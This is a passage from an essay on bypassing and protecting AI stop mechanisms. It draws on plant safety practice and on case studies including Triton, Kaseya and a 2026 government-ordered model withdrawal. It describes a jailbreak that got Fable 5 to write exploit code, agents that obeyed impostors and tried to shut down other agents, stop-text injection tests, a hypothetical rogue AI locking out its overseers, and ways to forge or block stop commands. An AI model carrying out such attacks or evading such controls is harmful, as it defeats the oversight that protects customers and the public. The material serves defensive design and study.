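6. **Visible indication.** The control room shows the bypass, and operators tell the next shift about it.
7. **Removal and record.** The technician checks that the new sensor reads normally, because removing the bypass during an abnormal reading could trip the plant. The log records who applied the bypass, who removed it and when, and auditors check the log later.

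Older plants often use a key switch for the bypass. Elliott, whose employer sells software for managing bypasses, complains that such switches leave no record of who turned them. HSE's inspectors look for keys left in the panel and for bypasses applied from a remote panel without the control room's knowledge. The second problem could easily arise with hosted AI, since a developer can relax a safeguard remotely without the customer noticing.

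### The standard's rules on bypasses

The second edition of IEC 61511 requires most of these steps. Under clause 11.7.2, which Elliott reproduces, designers must minimise the need for a bypass while hazards are present. They must also protect the means of bypassing against unauthorised use, for example with key locks or passwords backed by effective management controls. A note suggests enforcing time limits and capping the number of simultaneous bypasses. The operators' display must show status information critical to the safety function, which can include whether someone has bypassed it.

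Under clause 16.2, which covers operation, a plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and the maximum time it may last. The clause doesn't set that maximum, so each plant has to choose one it can justify.

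The 2003 edition, in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, recommends that bypasses leave alarms and manual shutdown working. AI companies could easily adopt this rule. If a deployer suspends an automatic stop, the monitor should still send alerts and the manual stop button should still work.

The standard doesn't specify whose signature a bypass needs. Under the 2003 edition, the site's own operation and maintenance plan must name the responsible people, departments and organisations. HSE's *Safety Management Systems Issues* (2006) instructs British inspectors to compare the site's allocation of responsibilities with the standard. A site might let a shift supervisor approve a one-hour bypass and require the plant manager's signature for a week-long one. But these clauses don't prevent it from giving that authority to a production manager who is under pressure to keep the plant running.

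The invoice agent from the earlier calculation shows how much the time limit matters. The manufacturer needed a combined probability of failure on demand of at most 0.005, and its two safeguards achieved 0.004. While the developer's remote stop is in bypass, only the bank's spending limit remains, and its probability of failure is 0.05. The stop could be in bypass for about eight and a half days a year before the average probability over that year exceeded 0.005.

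An unstopped fraud is about 13 times as likely during a bypass, however short, so a time limit doesn't remove the need for another safeguard. If a clerk checks every payment during the bypass and misses one fraud in ten, the combined probability is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, just within the target.

OpenAI's July 2026 tests were also a kind of bypass, because they ran with reduced safeguards. The isolated test environment was the main substitute protection. Anyone doing the kind of hazard analysis clause 16.2 requires would have had to consider what would protect outsiders if the isolation failed.

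### The disabled switch at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, near London. The tank had a gauge with alarms and, as a last protection, an independent switch meant to close the incoming valves if the petrol rose too high. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck. The switch didn't work either, and by 5:37 the tank was overflowing. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after six. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

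*Buncefield*, the Competent Authority's official investigation, traced the failure of the switch to a missing padlock. Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever to simulate a full tank, then returned the lever to horizontal, where a padlock was supposed to hold it. If the lever dropped below horizontal, it disabled the switch. The manufacturer had not explained this to the installers, who apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and left it off. After tests, the lever stayed unsecured, either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

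Nobody had decided to bypass the switch, so an approval rule alone would not have prevented the accident. A clear sign in the control room that the switch was disabled, or a check of the lever after each test, might have prevented it. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that kept the lever from going below horizontal. That was a better remedy than another instruction, because the lower position had no use on this tank.

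The depot had also knowingly operated without this protection. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the tank's previous switch didn't work, but they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived on 1 July. Another busy petrol tank had run without a working switch for at least nine months. The gauge that failed in December had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Because each safeguard was unreliable, the depot depended more on the other, and management had not examined the two together.

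The courts convicted five companies, fined them about £4.35 million in total and ordered them to pay another £4.1 million in costs. Independent auditors had visited the depot before the explosion, but according to the investigation they focused on whether a safety system existed, not whether people used it.

### Many may trip, few may bypass

Disabling the last automatic protection at the Buncefield fuel depot was easier than stopping the incoming fuel, when it should have been harder. A technician could disable the protection by forgetting a padlock. To stop two of the three incoming pipelines, supervisors had to telephone another terminal or use an alarm point on a neighbouring site. Their screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this.

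A well-run plant lets many people trigger an emergency stop but few people bypass it. A mistaken stop is obvious at once and usually results only in lost production, whereas a mistaken bypass has no visible effect until the danger arrives. The people who ask for a bypass also tend to be under pressure to keep working, so they shouldn't approve their own requests.

Any accounts clerk should be able to pause the invoice agent, because a late payment does little harm, but resuming it after a fraud alarm should require a second person. The agent can be allowed to stop itself or ask for help, but it should never hold a bypass key or approve a bypass for another agent.

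More people should be allowed to trigger small, local stops than large ones, because a clerk who pauses one agent by mistake inconveniences an office, while a developer's employee who withdraws a model can interrupt thousands of organisations. Restricting who may bypass a stop can do harm when stopping is itself dangerous, because the few people allowed to approve a bypass may be asleep or may know nothing about the emergency.

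### A hospital in an emergency

Suppose a hospital uses an agent, built on a hosted model, to assign beds, operating theatres and staff shifts. After a motorway pile-up, 60 injured people are on their way. Within ten minutes the agent cancels 140 appointments, opens hundreds of patient records and messages every off-duty nurse. This activity resembles an account takeover, so the developer's monitor switches the agent to read-only operation. The agent can still find free beds and propose a schedule, but staff have to enter every change by hand.

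The bed manager tells the hospital's safety officer, who calls the developer's duty engineer. The officer asks only for the power to assign beds and call in staff, because the hospital can manage without further cancellations that night. The engineer calls back on a number already on file, finds no sign of a foreign login, and checks that no other safeguard is being bypassed. They agree that a clerk will approve each batch of changes and that the agent may open only the records of patients who need a bed.

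The officer and the engineer both approve the bypass, because each knows something the other doesn't. The officer confirms that there is an emergency and that a clerk is available, and the engineer confirms that the alarm was probably false. The bypass lasts four hours, and every screen shows that it is active. The agent then returns to read-only operation until the engineer has dealt with the alarm. The two organisations review the log the next day.

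What the hospital should be allowed to bypass depends on why the developer imposed the limit. If the developer had found that a new version double-books operating theatres, the bypass should cover beds and shifts but not theatres, because the emergency would make that defect more dangerous. If an intruder really was in the account, the developer should refuse the bypass and give the hospital a clean account with new keys.

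The engineer may also fail to answer, so the contract could give the safety officer an emergency bypass that restores bed assignments and staff calls for one hour without anyone's permission. The developer would receive an immediate alert and could cancel the bypass if it had evidence of an intruder. A second hour would need the engineer's approval.

The following table proposes a division of powers for such a case, modelled on plant practice:

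| Role | May stop or limit | May do about a bypass | May not do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User (the bed manager) | Pause the agent in their own area | Request a bypass; end one early | Approve one |
| Deployer's safety officer | Stop all the hospital's agents | Approve a bypass of the hospital's own limits; jointly approve one of the developer's limits; use the one-hour emergency bypass | Extend the emergency bypass alone |
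| Developer's duty engineer | Limit or stop one customer's agent; withdraw a model from everyone in an emergency | Jointly approve a bypass for up to one shift | Bypass a stop while the customer is the suspected source of harm |
| Developer's management | Order any stop the contract allows | Approve longer bypasses and standing exemptions after a written hazard analysis | Lift a safety stop for commercial reasons |
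| Regulator | Order a stop where the law allows it | Inspect the records; order an unsafe bypass to end; decide whether to relax its own orders | Run the hospital's schedule or approve routine bypasses |

These powers depend on the developer hosting the model. A hospital that runs the model on its own machines can usually remove a limit without asking, so the developer's approval would be only a contractual requirement.

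### Exemptions for vetted customers

Developers also lift safeguards for selected customers long before any emergency. In 2025 Anthropic let some users work without its filters after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a filtered model, to the general public. At the same time, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which it described as the same model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas".

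The reason for allowing a bypass is similar to that in industrial plants. The safeguard gets in the way of legitimate work, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic admitted that it had tuned Fable 5's filters cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Mythos 5 is a narrow bypass because it only lifts some filters on what customers may ask, and Anthropic can still cut off their access. The first customers received a version without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic planned a version for biologists that lifted the biology and chemistry filters but kept the cybersecurity ones.

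By December 2026 Anthropic had turned such exemptions into a formal scheme with three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. The scheme includes most of the steps of a plant bypass. An organisation applies, describes its security work and proves its identity. The substitute protection includes stronger logins, frequent replacement of access keys and records, stored by default, that Anthropic can check for misuse. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, may enrol up to 75 people, and the most sensitive level allows 25. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the exemption until it is back within the limit. Activities such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks remain forbidden at every level.

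Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for the most sensitive level. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the government had already let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations after its June order against the two models.

The programme's rules set no expiry date for exemptions, although Anthropic may narrow or withdraw one if it sees a breach of its policies. In a plant, a bypass with no end date would be closer to a permanent modification, and the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires an analysis of how such a modification would affect safety. A yearly renewal would give Anthropic a reason to check whether a customer's staff or work had changed.

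The programme is also too slow for emergencies. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest level within two days and for the penetration testers' level within two weeks. An organisation that discovers an intruder needs an answer within hours, as Hugging Face did in July. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar scheme for its cybersecurity models, but Hugging Face joined it only after the attack. Organisations likely to need an exemption should apply before an emergency, just as the hospital should agree on its emergency bypass in advance.

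### When the customer is the danger

A bypass makes no sense if a fraudster can use it to switch off the protection against fraud. The customer's assurance does little to rule this out, so the developer needs evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic asks applicants for proof it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. Under an October version of the programme's rules, it may refuse an organisation because of its main business, the risk that someone could pass on the model's abilities, or the risk that someone could force the organisation to give access. Members need separate approval to use the exemption to serve their own clients.

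Vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee how each of its employees will behave, and access can spread further than intended. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, the restricted predecessor of Mythos 5, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group apparently didn't use it for attacks.

Monitoring is therefore an important substitute for the missing filter. But Anthropic lets customers who are already exempt from data storage keep that exemption when they join the programme for internal work. This leaves Anthropic with fewer records for detecting misuse by the people with the most dangerous access. Anthropic plans to let customers store the records on their own infrastructure and run automated monitoring there, which would close part of this gap.

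Developers can often give customers what they need without a bypass. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a finished result, such as a suggested repair. Users can't ask the model for an attack because they never give it instructions directly. Similarly, the hospital's read-only agent proposes a schedule and leaves the changes to people. When the customer might be the danger, developers should offer this kind of restricted service first and lift a safeguard only if it isn't enough.

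### When the developer refuses

If a developer never allows a bypass, its refusal may determine how quickly patients get a bed, even though it can't examine them. It would be making part of a medical decision without medical knowledge, and it could hardly claim that only the hospital was responsible for the consequences.

That is a strong argument against a flat refusal, but it doesn't give the hospital a right to every function it wants. The developer may know that the agent is double-booking theatres, which the hospital can't see from one night's schedule. The developer should be responsible for what it knows about the defect, for restricting no more functions than necessary, and for answering quickly. The hospital should be responsible for judging the medical need and for supervising the agent during the bypass. If the developer refuses, it should explain why and say which functions remain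 safe, so that the hospital can plan around the ones it can't use.

The hospital also needs a way to assign beds without the agent. HSE expects control-room operators to know how to shut the plant down safely while a bypass is active. Hospital staff should likewise know how to assign beds overnight using a printed bed list and a telephone tree, and should practise doing so. They will need to work this way if the developer refuses a bypass or the network fails.

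## Protecting the override from attackers

Approval rules for stops and bypasses only work if the people giving the orders are who they claim to be. Perez notes that anyone can press an escalator's stop button without cause, and that the sudden halt can injure riders. But that person has to be standing beside the escalator, whereas a remote override can be misused from another continent. For the manufacturer whose agent pays invoices, the main threats look like this:

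| Threat | How it could happen | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forged stop | A blackmailer sends a stop in the developer's name | Suppliers go unpaid until someone restores the agent |
| Blocked stop | A fraudster cuts the connection that would carry the stop | The fraudulent payments continue |
| Misuse by an insider | A developer's employee with real access stops the agent for a bribe | The order passes every technical check |
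| Takeover | An intruder uses an override channel that can also install software | The intruder controls the agent and can hide it |

A takeover is by far the worst of these, because the intruder can make the agent do anything its keys allow. Attackers have already used similar channels in a chemical plant's safety system and in office software.

### The Triton attack

In August 2017, the safety system at a plant in Saudi Arabia shut the process down for no apparent reason. Investigators from Mandiant, part of the security company FireEye, found malware they named Triton, which targeted the Schneider Electric Triconex controllers that trigger emergency shutdowns. Haji's *Triton (2017)* describes it as the first attack to target a safety instrumented system.

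Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports FireEye's reconstruction of the attack. The attacker gained remote access to the workstation engineers used for the safety controllers and deployed Triton from there to reprogram them. Some controllers detected a fault and entered their safe state, which stopped the plant and led to the investigation. In an analysis quoted by Security Affairs, FireEye judged "with moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident.

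Plant staff had missed an earlier warning. Julian Gutmanis, who was then working for a large oil and gas organisation in Saudi Arabia, said the attackers had already knocked out an emergency shutdown system at the plant in June. Staff took the failure for a mechanical problem. Rob Lee, head of the security company Dragos, says in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attacks Another Victim* that the intruder had been in the plant's network since 2014.

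Separate safety controllers protect a plant from faults in its ordinary controls, but the separation gives much less protection if an intruder can reach the computer that programs the safety controllers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to clean any laptop from another network before connecting it to the safety network. It also recommended an alarm whenever a controller's key switch was in "Program Mode", the setting for loading new logic, and told plants to remove the physical key, which a remote intruder can't turn, and lock it away.

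A household robot or a customer's server could have a similar switch that someone on site must turn before the developer can install anything. Stop commands should work in any switch position. Developers should also investigate any stop that is unexplained or fails a test as a possible attack. The reliability calculations assume such events are random faults, as the plant's staff apparently did in June.

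### The Kaseya attack

Kaseya, an American software company, sells a program called VSA that IT firms use to manage their clients' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in VSA servers to send ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, to the computers those servers managed. Kaseya estimated that the attackers had compromised fewer than 60 of its direct customers but up to 1,500 businesses those customers served. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close most of its roughly 800 shops because a supplier of its tills used the software.

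The clients' computers installed the ransomware because VSA was designed to install software. If VSA could only have switched the computers off, the criminals could still have closed the shops, but they couldn't have used it to encrypt anything. Kaseya took its own hosted servers offline as a precaution and told customers to switch off theirs. This limited the damage but left IT firms without their usual means of helping clients. AI companies that manage agents on customers' machines also need a way to shut off their remote channel, and customers need a way to stop their agents while it is off.

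### Agents that obey strangers

Unlike plant controllers, many AI agents take orders in ordinary language from anyone who can write to them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty researchers probe a group of agents for two weeks. Each agent could use email and a chat service, and had its own virtual machine where it could run commands and keep a permanent memory.

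This study is the source of the case mentioned earlier, in which an agent deleted its files on the orders of a stranger posing as its owner. At first the agent noticed the deception and refused. But in a new private conversation, it had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the same impostor. The researchers say in their summary that the agent also complied with an order to shut down, but the screenshot they published shows it only starting to prepare for a shutdown.

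The same agent agreed to follow a set of rules that an outsider could edit. When the outsider later added a rule about shutting down other agents, the agent tried to shut them down. In a third case, a researcher pressed this agent about a real privacy breach until it promised to leave the chat server. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it answered whenever someone new addressed it because it could not block messages. Its owner reversed the promise with a single instruction.

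These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were trying to break the agents, which had few restrictions on their tools. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in an agent's instructions, but note that this is much harder when an agent works across several services. They consider any agent that relies on a displayed identity vulnerable.

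Agents that ignore strangers may also ignore people who are trying to stop them for good reason. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a website could halt a harmful agent by displaying text that tells or persuades it to stop. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful requests covering eight kinds of task, such as collecting personal data and spreading misinformation. They tried four kinds of stop text on several models and in several set-ups, including agents instructed to ignore such text. This table gives the share of agents that halted as soon as they met the text, averaged over models and set-ups and leaving out agents that had already refused the task:

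| Stop text | Share that halted |
| --- | --- |
| Text chosen by a learning algorithm to convince the agent that its task is illegitimate | 47.1% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% |
| Legal notice citing computer-crime laws | 22.6% |
| Character string optimised on a small open model | 3.7% |

In the best case, 98% of agents halted. Averaged over the four texts, 46% halted with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and only 9% with Google's Gemma 4. When the agents had instructions to ignore stop signals, even the best text halted only 16% of them. Used as a safety function, the best text would have a probability of failure on demand of about 0.53, far too high for any safety integrity level. Real results would probably be worse, because the researchers made sure that every agent saw the text.

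The texts also stopped agents doing harmless tasks. An agent using GPT-5.2 completed 79% of these tasks on ordinary pages, 22% when the page contained the learned text, and less than 1% when it contained the handwritten command. Anyone who can put text on a page could therefore disrupt harmless agents. These figures come from single runs, and the test on harmless tasks used only one model. Lee and colleagues also didn't measure how well a developer's own shutdown works, so KILLBENCH is evidence against relying on text that an agent reads, not against remote overrides in general.

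Conventional software outside the model should therefore check where a stop order came from and then carry it out, so that the decision to accept or reject the order does not depend on the model's judgement.

### Signed and expiring commands

Software usually checks commands with digital signatures. The developer uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the text of a command. The receiving program has a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If someone changes "pause agent 12" to "pause all agents", the signature no longer matches the text and the program rejects the command.

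An attacker could still record a genuine stop command and resend it a week later. To prevent this, each command should contain an expiry time and a number that the receiver accepts only once. A stop command might name the manufacturer's agent, order it to pause, and remain valid for five minutes. The pause itself can last longer than that. A wrong clock or a lost record of used numbers could make the receiver reject a genuine stop, so the manufacturer still needs its own local cut-off.

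Anyone who steals the private key can sign commands that look genuine, and a developer that loses the key can no longer use that channel to stop its systems. Backup copies make loss less likely but theft more likely. Developers can keep the key in hardware that signs commands without revealing it, but an intruder who breaks into the system that sends signing requests may still obtain valid signatures.

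Using separate keys limits the damage from a stolen key. If a developer divides 10,000 customers evenly among 100 keys, a thief with one key can stop only 100 customers' agents. The key for stopping agents should also be different from the key for installing updates. But the developer then has more keys to protect and test, and stopping every customer's agents takes 100 signatures.

When the developer hosts the model, it can stop the model on its own servers without sending a command to the customer. An employee's login to the control system is then the equivalent of the signing key. The on-call engineer's account should be able to halt the model but not replace it.

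An attacker can still block a signed override message, so the developer can send it by several routes and require the receiver to confirm that the agent has stopped. If no confirmation arrives within a minute, the developer can stop serving the model and ask the manufacturer to have the bank cancel the agent's key.

### Approval by several people

Nor do signatures help against an employee who is entitled to sign. A developer can require several people to approve an order, but then a real emergency stop may fail because too few of them answer. Suppose three people hold keys. Each has a 1% chance per year of misusing the key or losing it to a thief, and a 10% chance of being unreachable when the developer needs a stop. If these events are independent, the choice looks like this:

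| Who must sign | Chance per year that a bad order is possible | Chance that a needed stop lacks signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |

The two-out-of-three rule makes the remote stop more likely to fail, though it looks like a good compromise. In the earlier example, the improved stop had a PFD of 0.08 against a limit of 0.1. Adding this rule raises the PFD to slightly more than 0.1, so the design misses its target. The developer could let one person pause a single customer's agent and require two signatures to withdraw a model from everyone. The figures are too optimistic if the keyholders use the same kind of laptop or answer to the same manager, because one theft or threat could then affect several of them.

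A public log makes misuse harder to hide. The developer adds each stop order to a list that nobody can alter without outsiders noticing, and customers can check whether the stop they received is on it. They could also see whether the developer stops its competitors unusually often. A detailed entry might reveal a customer's problems or warn a fraudster, so the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the order first and the details later. The receiver shouldn't have to wait for the log before it stops, since an attacker could then block the stop by taking the log offline, but it can safely require a log entry before it resumes.

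Developers also need outsiders to test these defences by attacking them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about, Axios reports. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. A similar test of an override should include attempts to forge a stop command, block a real one, and use the stop channel for something else.

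### A channel that can only reduce

The best protection against a takeover is a stop channel that can only restrict what the system does. It accepts a few commands, such as slow down, switch to read-only operation, pause or stop. It has no command for installing software, reading the customer's data or granting permissions.

The receiving program can enforce this with a simple rule. It keeps a list of what the agent may do, and each order contains a list of what the agent may continue to do. The new permissions are whatever appears on both lists:

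new permissions = current permissions ∩ permissions in the order

If the manufacturer's agent may read invoices, draft payments and send payments, an order that lists "read invoices" and "delete records" leaves it with only "read invoices". It still can't delete records because it didn't already have that permission. However many orders an intruder sends, the agent never has more permissions than it had before.

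If the stop channel can only reduce permissions, restoring them requires a separate route, with a different key and the manufacturer's approval. A false stop therefore lasts longer, and the developer can't use the stop channel to repair the defect that made a stop necessary. Reducing permissions can also cause harm. For example, an agent that runs a reactor's cooling has to hand over to a conventional controller before it loses permissions.

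The developer will usually still need a channel for sending updates, which an intruder could attack instead. But updates are seldom as urgent as stops, so there is time for several people to approve them and for the customer to test them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each new model for the Pentagon's version of Claude before installing it. When the developer hosts the model, it can make changes whenever it likes, so a reduce-only channel protects against a stolen on-call account but not against the company itself.

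### Licences built into chips

An attacker might be able to block a stop command, so another approach is to make the system stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) estimated that existing chips could support such licences within a year through a change to their firmware, the basic software built into them. The chips would need to verify their firmware, prevent a return to older versions, and store some data securely. Based on public documents, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, appeared to have all three features.

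Firmware can have a single weak point, so Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building thousands of small security circuits into each new chip. Each circuit controls something the chip needs in order to calculate correctly, and works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the circuit's usage allowance is zero.
2. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to a licensing authority.
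3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number.
4. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks its part of the chip until it gets another licence.

A licence can't be reused because the next random number will be different. The chip stores only the public key, so a thief who takes it apart won't find the private key needed to sign licences. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits that check licences without damaging the parts around them. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

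The licensing authority would then become the target. A thief with its keys could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends backups in different places, approval by several independent parties and different keys for different batches of chips. Licences would last for days so that the chips could keep working through a network failure, and people could deliver new ones by satellite link or on a storage device.

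Licences that last for days are too slow to stop the manufacturer's agent, which can empty an account in hours. They are better suited to stolen chips or to a large computing project that continues for weeks without permission. They also can't stop one model alone, because a chip without a licence stops running every model. Petrie mentions licences for particular models only as future work, and doesn't settle who would grant them, but suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement. The licence would be a developer's override only if a developer had the authority to grant it.

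The embedded version is still only a design. Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use. A flaw in the circuits could block legitimate work, and operators of data centres deliberately cut off from the internet might object to sending out the random numbers. According to Axios, CNAS said versions of the licensing technology already existed but would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks. It also wanted the countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate so that all such chips would have the mechanism.

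### Whether a required switch creates a new danger

Critics of H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, argue that it would create the kind of danger it is meant to prevent. In the CyberScoop commentary *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, O'Grady (2026) calls the required switch a "backdoor", a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. As banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, someone who took control of the switch could shut down services that millions of people need. O'Grady also expects foreign governments to avoid American agents with such a switch.

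The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) adds that the switch might not work when it is needed. In the article's opening scenario, a rogue AI system has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The article recommends rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

O'Grady's main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. The next year, a researcher found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. O'Grady wrongly says that the flaw let unauthorised people exploit the backdoor. The example is therefore a better warning about people blocking a stop command than about attackers forging one. O'Grady accepts that the comparison has limits,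 since the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages and an AI switch threatens the availability of a service.

For hosted models, most of the danger from attackers exists even without the bill. A developer can always stop serving a model from its own machines, and an intruder with enough access to them could too. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide after a government order. According to a report that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to do so. Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that this shows why a law is needed, because the government had to improvise with a trade rule that offered no defined thresholds or milder options. Under the bill, the government could order a stop, but the company would carry it out, and the government would not get its own access to the company's systems. The Clipper Chip, by contrast, would have given the government access to encrypted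 messages.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If a company has practised withdrawing a model from all users within minutes, an attacker who steals the right login can do the same more easily. The reply also fails for a model on a customer's own machines if the developer has no remote access to them, because a required override would give attackers a new way in. As written, the bill covers companies that offer their systems through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, so it mostly concerns systems that developers can already stop. But the government could revise the bill's definitions every year.

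The U.S. Congress bill has no rules on how companies must protect the switch, such as requirements for signed commands, separate keys or a second person's approval. It also doesn't specify how a company should check that an order really comes from the government, so a forger who could imitate an official order wouldn't need to break into the company. The bill gives the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to issue its first rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to build the switch before they have any official advice on building it well.

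Congress can still correct this by amending the bill. It was in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wants it passed before the session ends. An amended bill could require companies to authenticate every order, have outsiders test the switch by attacking it, and keep the ability to stop a system separate from the ability to change it. It could also exempt systems that run entirely on a customer's machines, if the customer maintains its own tested way to stop them. A power company could then use an American model without giving anyone outside the company a new way to switch the model off.

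## When one switch stops every customer

A developer can cut off all its customers with no attacker involved. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users because of a US government order. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news analysis, this was the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to an AI model. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July.

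### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released the filtered Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advertised Fable 5 as able to work on complex tasks for long periods without intervention. A sudden stop especially disrupts that kind of work.

Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day.

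The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The written order came at 5:21 p.m. AWS posted its notice about the withdrawal at 9:26 p.m., according to the outage tracker Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., so customers had a few hours' notice at most.

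Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access to it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that his stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, while his order covered foreign nationals from every country.

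### Why everyone lost access

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of every user, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, and no time to develop one because the order took effect immediately.

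Many requests also come from customers' programs, not directly from people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction could cover foreign employees who reach a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an agent. When an agent checks invoices overnight, the developer can't tell who will read the results or what citizenship they hold.

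Companies that resold the models had to withdraw them too. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its programming assistant, Copilot, but kept Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions began to fail, while new requests went to a fallback.

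Security teams had particular reason to complain. The consultant Camille Stewart Gloster explained in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers could make full use of such models. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. Their complaints don't show how much damage the ban did, and many customers could keep working with Opus 4.8.

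### The staged return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over a hundred US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick's letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also waived the licence requirement for giving foreign nationals at these organisations access inside the United States, known as "deemed exports". Anthropic could therefore restore service to some customers without checking each person's nationality.

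The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists Lutnick's three conditions: Anthropic had to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The government kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

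Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sent those requests to Opus 4.8. The filter flags harmless programming requests more often than the old one, so the product customers got back was slightly less useful than before.

The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticises the settlement for setting no criteria for reimposing the controls and for not guaranteeing notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic seems to agree that the risk remains. It warns investors in its prospectus that similar government actions could occur again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

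### The dispute over the danger

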